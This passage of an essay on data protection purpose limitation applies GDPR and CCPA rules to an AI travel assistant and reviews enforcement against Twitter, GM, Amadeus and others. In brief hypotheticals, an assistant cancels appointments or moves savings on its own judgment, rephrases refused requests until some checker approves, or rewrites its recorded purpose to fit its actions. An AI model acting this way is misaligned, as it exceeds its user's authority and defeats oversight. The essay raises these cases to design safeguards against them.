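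Suppose the assistant cancels the user's medical appointment because it falls on the day of the cheapest flight. Reading her calendar raises no question of compatibility, since finding free dates is part of booking the trip. Whether the cancellation is compatible is debatable. It is closely linked to the trip, because she cannot make both the flight and the appointment. But most people would expect the assistant to ask first, and the consequences depend on facts that the calendar may not show. She can easily rebook a routine check-up, but she may have waited months to see a specialist. Asking her before cancelling would be an effective safeguard.

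Article 6(4) also fits this case poorly, because it governs the use of personal data and the traveller's complaint would be about the lost appointment. An assistant can use her calendar for a compatible purpose and still do something she never authorised.

Next, the assistant reads her message to a friend about her knee operation and books an aisle seat so that she can stretch her leg. The link is close and the result is good for her, but the data concern her health and come from a private conversation. In a Working Party example that also combined health and travel, a doctor gave his wife, who ran a travel agency, the details of patients recently discharged from hospital so that she could sell them recuperative holidays. That use was incompatible, partly because the doctor owed his patients confidentiality and passed their data to someone else for profit.

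An assistant that quietly chooses the seat does neither of those things, so its use of the message is probably compatible, though some travellers would find it unsettling. Telling the airline about the operation is much harder to defend if anyone can book an aisle seat without giving a reason. Even if the use is compatible, a company that acts as controller must also satisfy Article 9, which prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

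Finally, suppose the company keeps her emails after the trip to improve a product. This is the clearest of the three cases, and the use is incompatible. Improving a product is only loosely connected to one traveller's flight, and people expect their emails to be confidential. The emails include her sister's message about losing her job. The sister has no relationship with the company and could not have expected it to keep her words. The traveller could consent to the company's use of her own data, but she could not consent for her sister.

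The company's best argument would come from *Digi*. If the assistant booked the wrong dates, using the messages involved to find and correct the fault would have a specific link to the service she asked for. That would justify keeping a few messages until the company had fixed the fault. It would not justify a permanent archive, and it is open to dispute whether it would cover testing a new version of the assistant on her old messages.

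### Running the test in software

Article 6(4) refers to the "intended" further processing, so a controller can usually assess compatibility before the processing starts. An agent that chooses its own steps would need that assessment when it accesses the data. In *Purpose limitation under the GDPR*, a master's thesis at Tilburg University, Kostadinova investigated whether software could provide it.

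She assembled 60 cases from guidance, court decisions and other sources, including the Working Party's examples, some of which she split into versions with and without valid consent. She described each case with 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether the controller had informed people of the new use, whether it had more power than they did, and whether the use would harm them. She then trained several classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones, to predict whether a use was compatible. A program that always answered "incompatible" would have been right 63% of the time. The best classifiers were right 86% of the time, misjudging about eight of the 60 cases.

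The figure is encouraging for such a small dataset, but it is weak evidence of how a classifier would perform inside an agent. Kostadinova tested the classifiers by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the cases, and had too few for a separate test set. A rule that used a single feature did about as well as a full decision tree, and she thought this might be a reason to review the features. One feature recorded whether a new legal ground compensated for the change of purpose, which is very close to recording the answer the classifiers were meant to predict.

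A more basic difficulty is that a person had filled in all 13 answers before any classifier was run. Deciding whether a use will harm someone is a large part of the legal problem, and the classifiers received that decision as an input. Kostadinova herself found it hard to say whether a supermarket has power over customers who would lose their loyalty discounts, or whether intimate but inoffensive holiday photos are sensitive. She concluded that no existing method could fully automate Article 6(4), because its vague terms call for judgement more than logic. The Working Party had similarly warned, when discussing the school and the charity, that the assessment cannot be reduced to a "mechanical check".

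Some factors are easier to code than others. Software can verify many safeguards, such as whether a file is encrypted or whether codes have replaced the names in it. It can also enforce a time limit. A timer set for the end of the tests would have deleted Digi's copy. Software can assess sensitivity only partly. It can recognise a medical record and often a message about surgery, but it may miss what somebody could infer from a year of shopping records.

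When both purposes come from a fixed list, people can decide in advance which pairs are closely enough linked. This is much harder with free text. Kostadinova examined a public register of 53,423 purposes that organisations had reported to the Dutch data protection authority, and found misspellings, empty fields and fragments such as "working together on scientific". The authority had recorded the entries without checking their content. A current language model could cope with the misspellings, but it could not tell from an entry whether the organisation had stated its real purpose.

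Expectations and consequences need the most judgement. A language model could try to supply the yes-or-no answers that Kostadinova entered by hand, and it would probably do well on textbook cases. But it would then be making the judgement itself, often without relevant facts, such as what the company told the traveller when she signed up or how long she had waited for her appointment.

Errors matter more because an agent makes so many decisions. Most of its choices serve the original purpose and need no compatibility test, but the software has to recognise the ones that do. In *Doolin*, a specialist regulator and a court both missed a new purpose that the Court of Appeal thought obvious. Suppose an agent makes 300 choices an hour and one in ten involves a new purpose. Even if the software identified all 30 and judged 86% of them correctly, it would get about four wrong every hour. Sending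 all 30 to the traveller would avoid relying on the software's judgement, but she could probably book the trip herself in less time.

More practically, people could judge kinds of use in advance, and software could apply their decisions. The company could allow the assistant to read calendar entries when choosing dates, require it to ask before cancelling anything, and forbid it to copy health details into a booking form. The software would refuse any new use the rules did not cover, or refer it to the traveller. Such rules would be cruder than Article 6(4) and would sometimes block a use she would have welcomed, such as the aisle seat.

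## What regulators did when companies reused data

In *Digi*, the company copied its customers' data to fix errors in the service they were paying for. Between 2022 and 2026, regulators in the United States and Spain penalised four other companies for taking data that people had supplied for one service and using it for advertising, insurance scores or an unrelated product.

### Twitter's security phone numbers

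From 2013, Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address to help protect their accounts, for instance by texting them a login code. It also used these details for advertising, matching them with lists of phone numbers and email addresses uploaded by advertisers, who could then aim ads at the matched users. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, this affected more than 140 million users.

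Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and described it as inadvertent. In May 2022, nine years after the practice began, it agreed to pay $150 million, roughly 5% of its 2019 advertising revenue. The public knew nothing about the practice for the first six of those years.

The FTC could seek such a large sum because Twitter was already under an order. Twitter had settled with the FTC in 2011, after hackers broke into accounts, and agreed not to mislead users about how it protected their private information. In 2022, the government mainly alleged that Twitter had deceived users and violated that order. The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation for companies, so the case depended on what Twitter had told people. If Twitter had mentioned advertising when it asked for the phone numbers, the government would have had a much weaker case.

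The government invoked purpose limitation indirectly in its case against Twitter. Twitter had publicly promised to follow Privacy Shield, a set of rules for transferring data from Europe to the United States that prohibited uses incompatible with the purpose of collection. The settlement barred Twitter from profiting from the data it had obtained deceptively. It also required Twitter to let users secure their accounts without giving a phone number. This protects users better than another promise would, because Twitter has no number to misuse if they don't provide one.

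### Healthline's article titles

Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has included a purpose limitation rule. Companies may use personal information only for the purposes for which they collected it, or for another purpose that they have disclosed and that is compatible with the context of collection.

The state's Attorney General applied this rule to Healthline, which publishes health articles online. Healthline's trackers sent advertisers the titles of articles people were reading. Some titles suggested that a reader had, or was worried about, HIV, Crohn's disease or multiple sclerosis, as Fenwick's *California AG Secures Record $1.55M CCPA Settlement Against Healthline* explains.

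Healthline told readers they could refuse tracking, but its consent banner did not turn tracking off, and the company kept sending identifying data to advertisers after readers had opted out. According to Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces $1.55M CCPA Settlement with Healthline.com*, a lawyers' summary, the Attorney General attributed this to Healthline misconfiguring one of its opt-out tools and never testing it. Healthline responded that a vendor might have failed to block every tracker.

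The state found all this through its own investigation. In July 2025 Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million, the largest CCPA penalty at the time, according to WilmerHale's *California AG Issues Largest Monetary Penalty in Most Recent CCPA Enforcement Action* (2025). The company also has to fix its opt-outs, audit its contracts with advertisers and report to the Attorney General annually for three years.

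The settlement also bars Healthline from sharing article titles that may reveal a diagnosis. Software can enforce this ban once someone decides which titles may do so.

### General Motors and the driver ratings

General Motors (GM) sold drivers a connected car service, OnStar, which gives directions and can call an ambulance after a crash. Its Smart Driver feature gave them feedback on habits such as hard braking. When drivers signed up for the feature, GM told them it would use their driving data to help them drive better. In its California privacy notice, GM denied selling data about their behaviour or location.

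According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), GM had been selling driving data since 2020 to two data brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, which wanted to rate drivers for car insurers. LexisNexis also received data on where people parked, which could reveal visits to a clinic or a place of worship, although it did not use locations in its ratings. Verisk's contract prohibited GM from sending it precise locations.

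GM's internal rules should have prevented the data sales. Under its 2019 privacy policy, staff were not supposed to use data for marketing without further notice or consent if the notice mentioned only a specific service. The policy also required a risk assessment, but GM could not produce one for its original decision to sell the data. The sales apparently went ahead without anyone having to show that they complied with the policy or with the purpose GM had declared to its customers.

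In 2023, CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, asked GM how it used and disclosed driving data. GM's answer mentioned emergency responders and companies that customers had chosen, but left out the two brokers. The public learned of the sales on 11 March 2024, when the *New York Times* reported that insurers had raised some drivers' premiums using data from GM. The company announced that it was stopping the sales immediately.

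GM settled with California on 8 May 2026, and the Napa Superior Court approved the terms four days later. Under the court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), GM must pay $12.75 million but admits no liability. For five years, it may not, without consent, sell or disclose driving data to consumer reporting agencies (companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and others). This partly repeats a 2025 FTC order, which, as Hunton notes, included a similar five-year ban.

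GM also has 180 days to delete the driving data it kept, unless customers consent or an exception applies. One exception covers research and work to "develop products, services, or technology", as long as the work excludes marketing and GM gives outsiders only data that no longer identify anyone. The Article 29 Working Party would probably have considered that purpose too vague for a privacy notice.

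Under the judgment, deletion is even less certain for the data that GM had already sold. GM has to ask the brokers to delete them, and may not send a broker more data until the broker confirms that it has received the request, which it can do without deleting anything.

### Which California case came first

Lawyers disagree about which of these cases first enforced purpose limitation. WilmerHale says Healthline was the first case in which a state regulator did so under a general privacy law, and DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026) likewise counts GM as the second such case under the CCPA. Hunton calls GM the first CCPA settlement to focus on data minimisation and purpose limitation. The California Attorney General's press release on the GM settlement, *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), claims a first only for data minimisation.

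California accused Healthline of violating the purpose limitation principle ten months before it accused GM. It alleged that Healthline had used readers' information in ways inconsistent with the purposes for which it was collected. Its allegation against GM was more detailed. California argued that drivers had supplied their data to receive OnStar services, that helping insurers set premiums had nothing to do with those services, and that GM had never disclosed this purpose.

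California added that disclosure probably wouldn't have helped GM, since the new purpose was too remote from the original one. The state's regulations give a similar example of a company that uses data collected for cloud storage to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* concludes that the state treats purpose limitation as a limit on what companies may do with data, as well as a duty to disclose. This is stricter than the approach in the Twitter case or the French decision against Google.

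No judge has ruled on California's reading, because both companies settled. DLA Piper also cautions that the facts were unusually clear, since GM was making sales that its privacy policy denied. The case would have been harder against a company whose policy said "we may share data with partners to develop new services." The California rule took effect three years after GM began selling the data, so the purpose limitation claim could cover only about the last 14 months of sales.

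### Whether the GM penalty exceeded the gains

GM made about $20 million nationwide from the sales. California's penalty was about 64% of that, so on its own it would have left GM with more than $7 million of the revenue.

But the penalty covers only California, which has about 12% of the US population. If Californian drivers accounted for the same share of the sales, GM earned around $2.3 million from their data and paid a penalty more than five times that amount. GM may have earned even less, because California forbids insurers to set premiums using driving data, and no insurer had ordered a report on a Californian driver.

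A penalty of five times the gain deters a company that expects to be caught at least one time in five. GM sold the data for about four years before the newspaper report, and it had reason to think customers would never find out. The penalty therefore seems large enough to deter only practices that regulators usually detect.

The penalty was also far below the legal maximum. The complaint sought $2,663 for each violation of the CCPA and $7,988 for each intentional one. GM had sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians. Even with only 200,000 people and one unintentional violation each, the maximum would have exceeded $500 million. The penalty comes to no more than about $64 a person, and half of it was for breaches of the state's unfair competition law.

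On the other hand, California imposed a record penalty even though its drivers had lost no money. The same insurance law had protected them from the higher premiums that some drivers in other states paid. This matters for declared purposes generally, because much of the harm from reusing data is hard to measure in money. The Lisbon traveller's sister might never lose money if a company kept her email, but she would still have reason to object.

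### Amadeus and the old bookings

Amadeus, a Spanish company, runs one of the world's largest systems for booking flights and hotels. It deals with airlines and travel agencies, so many travellers don't know it holds their data. The Lisbon traveller's ticket could easily be in its records.

In 2021 and 2022 Amadeus signed contracts with two hotel chains for a pilot project to build profiles of travellers by comparing its booking records with the hotels' customer data. The data included passport numbers, dates of birth, dietary preferences and payment details, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines Amadeus IT Group €14.4M for passenger data profiling*. Some of the bookings dated from 2019. EU rules required Amadeus to take individual bookings offline within 72 hours, destroy them within three years and open the archived ones only for billing disputes.

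Amadeus had made no specific promise to these travellers. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new products, but the AEPD considered this too general for people who had no direct relationship with the company. A German airline whose passengers were affected said it had known nothing about the project and had no control over what Amadeus did with its central reservation system.

The AEPD began investigating after an anonymous complaint in September 2023, which alleged that Amadeus had used more than 12 billion records. Amadeus replied that it had relied on its legitimate interests, a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent if its interests outweigh the rights of the people concerned. But Amadeus had not weighed the two in detail in its own assessment. A slide from its internal "privacy week" in 2022 listed reasons not to rely on legitimate interests for this project, and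 the AEPD agreed with those reasons. Amadeus allowed travellers to object, but as Inside Privacy's *Amadeus IT Group Receives GDPR Fine* points out, this was useless to people who had never heard about the project.

Amadeus disputes the AEPD's view of the law. The company says in PhocusWire's *Spain fines Amadeus traveler profiling pilot* that the pilot lasted three months, looked for aggregated statistical patterns and involved no sharing of personal data outside the company. It also told the AEPD that it had abandoned the platform partly for data protection reasons and had never sold it. Amadeus's internal checks may therefore have worked, but only after it had used the old bookings.

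The AEPD set the fine at 18 million euros, half for failing to inform travellers and half for lacking a legal ground. This was about 0.4% of the company's 2023 revenue, while the GDPR allows up to 4%. Amadeus paid 14.4 million euros on 29 May 2025, after a 20% discount for paying voluntarily. The AEPD published the decision almost a year later, on 26 May 2026, which explains why some accounts date the fine to 2026. Payment ended the AEPD's procedure, but Amadeus did not admit liability and kept the right to go to court. After the decision was published, it said it would contest the fine.

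### Purpose creep under other headings

The AEPD did not fine Amadeus for breaching purpose limitation, although the company had used the bookings for a new purpose. The notice in Spain's official gazette, AEPD's *Resolución de 17 de junio de 2026* (2026), cites only Article 14, on informing people when their data come from someone else, and Article 6, on legal grounds. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the AEPD criticised the company for not properly assessing whether the new purpose was compatible with the old one. But that assessment is part of Article 6(4), so the criticism did not mean the AEPD had applied Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation rule.

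Smaller cases follow the same pattern. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public database of fines, lists a Spanish company that paid 1,200 euros in 2025 for using personal data for a purpose that did not match the original one. The database classifies the case as "insufficient legal basis for data processing" and cites only Article 6. It puts the Amadeus case in the same category.

A company that reuses data for an incompatible purpose needs a separate legal ground for the new use. Without one, it breaches both the purpose limitation rule and the requirement to have a legal ground, and the regulator can choose which to cite. A finding that the company had no legal ground is probably easier to defend in court than a finding of incompatibility, which is the kind the Hungarian court annulled in *Digi*.

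The choice of provision makes little practical difference to the company. Genuine consent would normally fix either problem, and the AEPD's reasoning about what travellers could expect would have supported a decision on compatibility just as well. But anyone who judged purpose limitation by counting citations of Article 5(1)(b) would miss one of the largest fines Spain has imposed for reusing data.

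### What the fine statistics can show

The broadest count comes from the *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) by the law firm CMS, which maintains the tracker database. The report lists 3,062 fines from 2018 to 1 March 2026. The 2,685 fines with complete details totaled about 6.11 billion euros. The most frequent reasons for significant fines were a missing legal ground and a breach of the GDPR's general principles.

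Neither category shows how often regulators punish purpose creep. The general principles category combines purpose limitation with accuracy, data minimisation and several other duties, and CMS's summary does not separate them. Cases like Amadeus appear under missing legal grounds, together with cases against companies that never had a valid reason to collect the data. DLA Piper estimates that data minimisation is a basis for roughly 10% of privacy decisions worldwide, but that figure does not measure purpose limitation.

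The figures also vary greatly between countries:

- Spain has published the most fines for seven years in a row and accounts for more than a third of the entries in the database. Italy, Romania and Poland come next.
- Ireland has issued nine of the ten largest fines, including the record of 1.2 billion euros against Meta in 2023 for unlawful transfers of data abroad.
- Luxembourg had imposed a fine of 746 million euros on Amazon, but a court set it aside in March 2026 and returned the case to the authority.

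Spain may lead partly because it publishes more of its decisions, and not only because it is stricter. In some countries publishing a decision is a separate sanction, so authorities there publish fewer of them. CMS believes the true number of cases is considerably higher than its total. The average fine of 2.28 million euros is also misleading, because a few enormous fines raise it. Amadeus's fine ranks 41st in the database and the 1,200-euro fine ranks 2,581st, with several hundred entries below it.

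### Whether regulators rarely enforce the principle

In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Finck and Biega name insufficient enforcement of data protection law as one of four obstacles to making the two principles work in practice. Regulators have been active since then. The law firm CMS added 440 fines, totalling 487.6 million euros, to its GDPR Enforcement Tracker in its latest reporting year. In California, two of the Attorney General's first eight CCPA cases included a purpose limitation claim, and both cases date from 2025 or later.

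PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That figure may make enforcement look weaker than it is, because some complaints are unfounded and regulators settle others without a penalty. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a review of studies published up to March 2022, warns that official statistics give only limited insight into how the law works in practice. A rising number of fines could mean better enforcement or more violations.

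The claim is therefore mostly right if it means that regulators seldom punish a company for breaching purpose limitation by name, but too strong if it means that companies can reuse data without consequences. Regulators often act against the same conduct under rules on deception, transparency or legal grounds. Those rules work best against a company that has lied or said nothing, and less well against one that honestly declared a broad purpose and then kept to it.

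Regulators seem to be worse at detecting reuse than at punishing it. The regulator's own investigation uncovered the reuse only in the Healthline case. Twitter reported itself, a newspaper exposed GM, and the AEPD depended on an anonymous complainant. Nobody knows how many similar projects had no such complainant, so the four penalties are little help in estimating a company's chances of being caught.

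Another obstacle Finck and Biega list is that personal data is hard to remove from a trained AI model without great expense. GM can delete a database of car journeys, but a company that has trained a model on people's messages may have to retrain it to remove them. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to act before training starts.

### Private messages and AI training

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for many of the largest technology companies, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that they obtained through agents and similar personalised tools. After what the DPC called extensive engagement, the companies committed not to do so.

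The plan is an example of reuse by the provider, which can happen even when the agent stays within its task. If the Lisbon assistant properly opens the sister's email about her spare room, and the company behind it then copies the email into a training set, the new purpose is the company's, and the company is responsible for it as a controller.

This distinction affects which safeguard would work. Checking the agent's requests would not have prevented the reuse, because this request was proper. Narrower access would leave the company with less data to reuse, but would not stop it from reusing what it had. Effective controls would have to apply after the email is released, such as deleting the agent's working data when the task ends or keeping that data out of the systems that prepare training data. But even a provider that never trained on private messages could supply an agent that read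 far more of the mailbox than the trip required.

The Commission was particularly concerned about people like the sister, who probably don't know that an agent is reading their messages. It considers training on private communications a serious intrusion and a breach of the GDPR. It also told the companies not to train on health data and other special categories unless they fully comply with the law. Several have also made commitments on this, but discussions continue.

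The Data Protection Commission has often used this kind of persuasion. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on AI supervision between 2021 and 2025, describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which staff try to influence products before companies start processing data. The report records a large increase in such work on AI, partly because of generative models.

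A commitment of this kind is much faster than a formal decision. The Commission said its discussions took place "in recent weeks", and they ended before the planned training. The FTC penalised Twitter more than two and a half years after the company disclosed its conduct, and California penalised GM more than two years after the report on the company, but neither could undo the original use of the data.

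In most other respects, a decision is more useful than a commitment. It names the company, sets out the facts and the law, and gives other regulators and courts something to follow. The company can also challenge it, which tests whether the regulator was right. The Irish Commission hasn't published the companies' names or the wording of their commitments, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a private communication, how long the commitments last, or whether a company might try again after changing its terms of service.

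The consequences of a breach are also less certain. Because Twitter's 2011 order was binding, the company faced a large penalty when it misled users again. If a company broke its commitment to the Irish Commission, the Commission would probably have to open an inquiry and prove a GDPR violation from the beginning. However, the company could hardly claim that it had not known the regulator's view, and the GDPR treats an intentional violation as a reason for a higher fine. The Commission has been willing to impose very large fines.

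Detecting a broken commitment would be the harder problem. The Commission has promised to make sure the companies keep their word, but it has not explained how it will check what goes into their training data. When a regulator asked GM directly about its sales, GM gave a misleading answer. Users are in an even weaker position, because someone who connects an assistant to her mailbox cannot tell whether its provider made the commitment.

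## Who is allowed to change the purpose

A company that has promised to use data for only one purpose may be free to change that purpose later. A declared purpose does not bind anyone who can change it themselves, so it matters who can make the change, whether the people affected hear about it, and whether they can object before it takes effect.

### New purposes set by law

In the United Kingdom, Parliament has decided in advance that some new uses are compatible with any original purpose. Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which Parliament added in 2025, keeps a compatibility test much like the EU's five factors. But a controller can skip the test if the new use is listed in Annex 2, which includes detecting crime, collecting tax, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. The list took effect on 5 February 2026, according to RPC's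 *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* (2026).

One entry on the list covers requests from public bodies. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), a company can answer such a request without considering whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Under the ICO's *Schedules* (2025), the public body has to confirm that it needs the information, so the company largely relies on the body's own statement of its purpose. The company must still check that the reuse is a targeted and proportionate way of achieving the new purpose, under the ICO's *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?*. Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined* (2026) stresses that a compatible use also needs its own legal ground.

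A minister, but not a company, can add to the list. The addition must safeguard certain public interests, such as public security, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it, so the rule changes in public. People may learn about a particular reuse from a privacy notice, but Article 8A gives them no veto. If they originally consented to the collection of their data, however, the controller must usually ask for their consent again where it reasonably can.

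In the EU, a judge can allow data to be used for a new purpose in a single case. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a party to a Swedish civil suit wanted to see an electronic staff register kept for tax checks. Helbing explains in *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* that national law may permit such disclosure, but that the court must ask whether it strictly needs all the data. The court should prefer a less intrusive order, such as one covering fewer people or a shorter period, if that would be enough.

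*Quo Vadis Purpose Limitation?* (2023), an article in the *European Law Review*, criticises the CJEU for accepting that nobody has to assess compatibility if a law already makes the new use lawful. It argues that purpose limitation and lawfulness are separate requirements, and that a new use should have to meet both. This is a reasonable concern, because a legislature could otherwise remove the limit just by authorising the new use. In the Swedish case, however, the judge's proportionality check partly substitutes for a compatibility test. The suit was between two companies, so the workers in the register, who were not parties, depended on that check. A broad statute that no judge applied case by case would protect them much less.

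### Routine uses and tax records

Under the US Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency generally needs a person's written consent before it discloses a record about them. The Act makes an exception for a "routine use", which it defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses, although a court can review them. The agency publishes the list in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, which few of the people concerned are likely to read. It must allow 30 days for comments on a new routine use, but it can go ahead despite objections.

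Congress took this power over tax records away from the agencies in 1976, after the Watergate scandal and White House efforts to harass political enemies. It made the records confidential and reserved for itself the power to make exceptions. One exception, in section 6103 of the tax code, allows the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to share information with another agency for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in that investigation may receive the information, and they may use it only for that investigation. The lawsuits over the IRS's sharing of addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) concern this section, not routine use.

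The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described three ICE requests for IRS data in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In February 2025 ICE asked for data on about 700,000 people, and the IRS refused because the request did not meet the legal requirements. In June ICE asked for data on more than 7 million people. It mentioned criminal investigations but said its "primary goal" was to add recent addresses to its own data, and the IRS refused again. Within a week ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. This time Treasury officials told IRS staff to bypass the official in charge of the legal review and ask a different one, who approved the request the same day. In August the IRS sent ICE about 47,000 addresses, even though ICE had named a single employee as personally engaged in every investigation.

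The IRS had changed how it checked requests, although Congress had not changed the statute. ICE was supposed to supply an address for each person. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that, for about 90% of the addresses it released, the IRS matched only a name and a taxpayer number. In the address field, it looked only for a five- or nine-digit number that could be a ZIP code, and some entries that passed read "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it released had defective entries, so most entries may have been complete. But its software tested whether the form was filled in, which reveals little about why ICE wanted the data.

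The district court found that the IRS had departed from its earlier policy of strict confidentiality without acknowledging or explaining the change. The government argued that the broader data-sharing policy did not exist. Taxpayers had no chance to object before the transfer. A tax advice charity, a small-business association and two unions sued instead, and the government disputed their right to sue.

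In November 2025 the court blocked further sharing unless the IRS strictly complied with section 6103. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order on 8 September 2026. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the judges said the new procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code and warned that officials who wilfully disclose tax data face civil and criminal consequences. In February the appeals court had declined to block the two agencies' underlying agreement because its text only restated the statute's conditions.

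A Massachusetts court has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already has. The government's appeal was still pending in mid-September, with a hearing set for 7 October. All of these rulings are preliminary, so the courts have decided only who is likely to win. But the two decisions from Washington already show that the wording of a limit on purpose can stay the same while officials loosen the procedure that enforces it.

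### Singapore's contact-tracing promise

Singapore's TraceTogether app and token recorded which other users a person had been near, to help health officials find people exposed to Covid-19. According to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said in June 2020 that there was "no intention" to use it to catch people breaking existing rules. But police already had the power to demand any data for a criminal investigation, and they had asked for TraceTogether data after a murder in May.

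Balakrishnan noticed a possible problem only in October, according to Techgoondu's *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (2021). The public learned of it on 4 January 2021, when another minister told Parliament about the police power. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the criminal procedure code when he gave his assurance.

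The minister had made a promise on behalf of the police that he had no power to make, so strictly speaking, nobody had rewritten the purpose. By then 78% of residents were taking part. Users could ask the government to delete their data from its servers unless they had tested positive, and migrant workers had to take part.

Parliament passed a new law in February 2021 under an urgent procedure. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, sets out its terms. Public agencies could use the data only for contact tracing or for investigating seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism and kidnapping, even if another statute allowed other uses. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law was weaker than the original promise, but it gave users more protection than they had actually had because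 it bound the police.

It seems to have worked, at least by the government's account. In April 2022, Shanmugam said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that police had requested the data only once, for the May 2020 murder. The government had deleted the personal data by February 2024, except data from that case, which police will keep indefinitely for any later legal challenges, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

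Lim (2021), an opposition politician, argued in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the government could have avoided the row by being clear about the police power from the start. Companies that supply AI assistants could likewise tell a user, before she connects her mailbox, that police may be able to demand her messages whatever purpose she declared.

### New terms for old data

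Companies often reserve the right to amend their own terms, and many people never read the new version. In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), the FTC warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts sharing customers' data or using it to train AI, and tells customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) concludes that updating a privacy policy, long the standard practice, may not be enough notice.

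The FTC had acted on such a change two decades earlier. It charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without notifying them or getting their consent, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

The FTC warned companies against hiding a change of purpose and applying it to data people have already supplied, but it did not rule out new purposes altogether. A company that announced its new terms prominently and applied them only to new data would probably be safe. Customers who disliked the terms could leave before supplying more. But leaving would not protect the data they had already supplied, so a company needs to ask permission to use those data for a new purpose, not just give notice.

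### Who may amend the Lisbon task

The Lisbon traveller can widen her assistant's purpose because she had the right to grant the access in the first place. If she writes "book me a car there too", she legitimately amends the purpose. If she asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters, it should treat that as a separate task with its own purpose. Otherwise "travel" would gradually come to include managing her mailbox.

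She should still agree to something definite. Under Article 8A, consent makes a new purpose compatible only if that purpose is "specified, explicit and legitimate". By that standard, "do whatever you think best" would not be enough. If a change gives the assistant more access or lets it spend more, the assistant should restate the new task and wait for her approval. The record should contain her own words, the time, the purpose before and after the change, and her reply. With only the assistant's paraphrase, nobody could later check whether the assistant had understood her.

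The record also has to show that the words came from her. An email in her mailbox may contain the sentence "please send us a copy of your passport", but its sender has no authority over the assistant.

The company behind the assistant can change its standing instructions at any time, probably without the traveller seeing them. It doesn't need her permission to narrow what the assistant may do, for instance by requiring her approval before every payment, though it should tell her if this affects the service. But if it adds "note which customers seem worried about money and offer them a loan", it would be using her mailbox for its own purpose, much as if it had quietly amended its terms. That is legitimate only if it tells her beforehand and she agrees, and she should be able to refuse and still get her trip booked.

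An employer that deploys an assistant on its own files is in a stronger position, because it granted the access and can change the purpose. It must still honor what it told its staff and customers when it collected their data.

To show that a change was proper, the company needs dated copies of every version of its instructions, not just the current one, along with the name of whoever approved each version, the reason for the change, and any notice it gave users. It must also be able to match each action to the version in force at the time. In the IRS case, for example, emails allowed a judge to work out who had refused ICE's requests, who had approved the last one, and who had told staff to switch reviewers.

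The assistant may revise its plan but not its purpose. If the airline cancels a user's flight to Lisbon, looking for another one is a new step towards the same trip. If the assistant decides that she can't afford Lisbon and starts moving her savings around, it has given itself a new goal, even if its reasoning is sound. Taking a train to Porto and a bus from there is a less clear case, because it might be a sensible way to reach Lisbon or a different holiday from the one she wanted. The assistant can propose such a change, but she has to approve it.

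This requires two records, one of the purpose and one of the successive plans. The assistant can write the plans, but it must not be able to edit the purpose, or it could later change the purpose to fit what it had done. The log should also keep refusals. Otherwise, an assistant that was refused access by one checking program could rephrase the request or try other checkers until one approved it. ICE got its addresses on the third attempt, after Treasury officials changed the reviewer.

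Finally, another agent may pass the assistant a new goal. Suppose the hotel's booking agent asks for the traveller's passport number, which the hotel may need, and her travel history, which it wants for marketing. The hotel's agent can't change her purpose, so both are only requests. The assistant can share the passport number if the booking requires it, but should refuse to share the travel history or refer that request to her.

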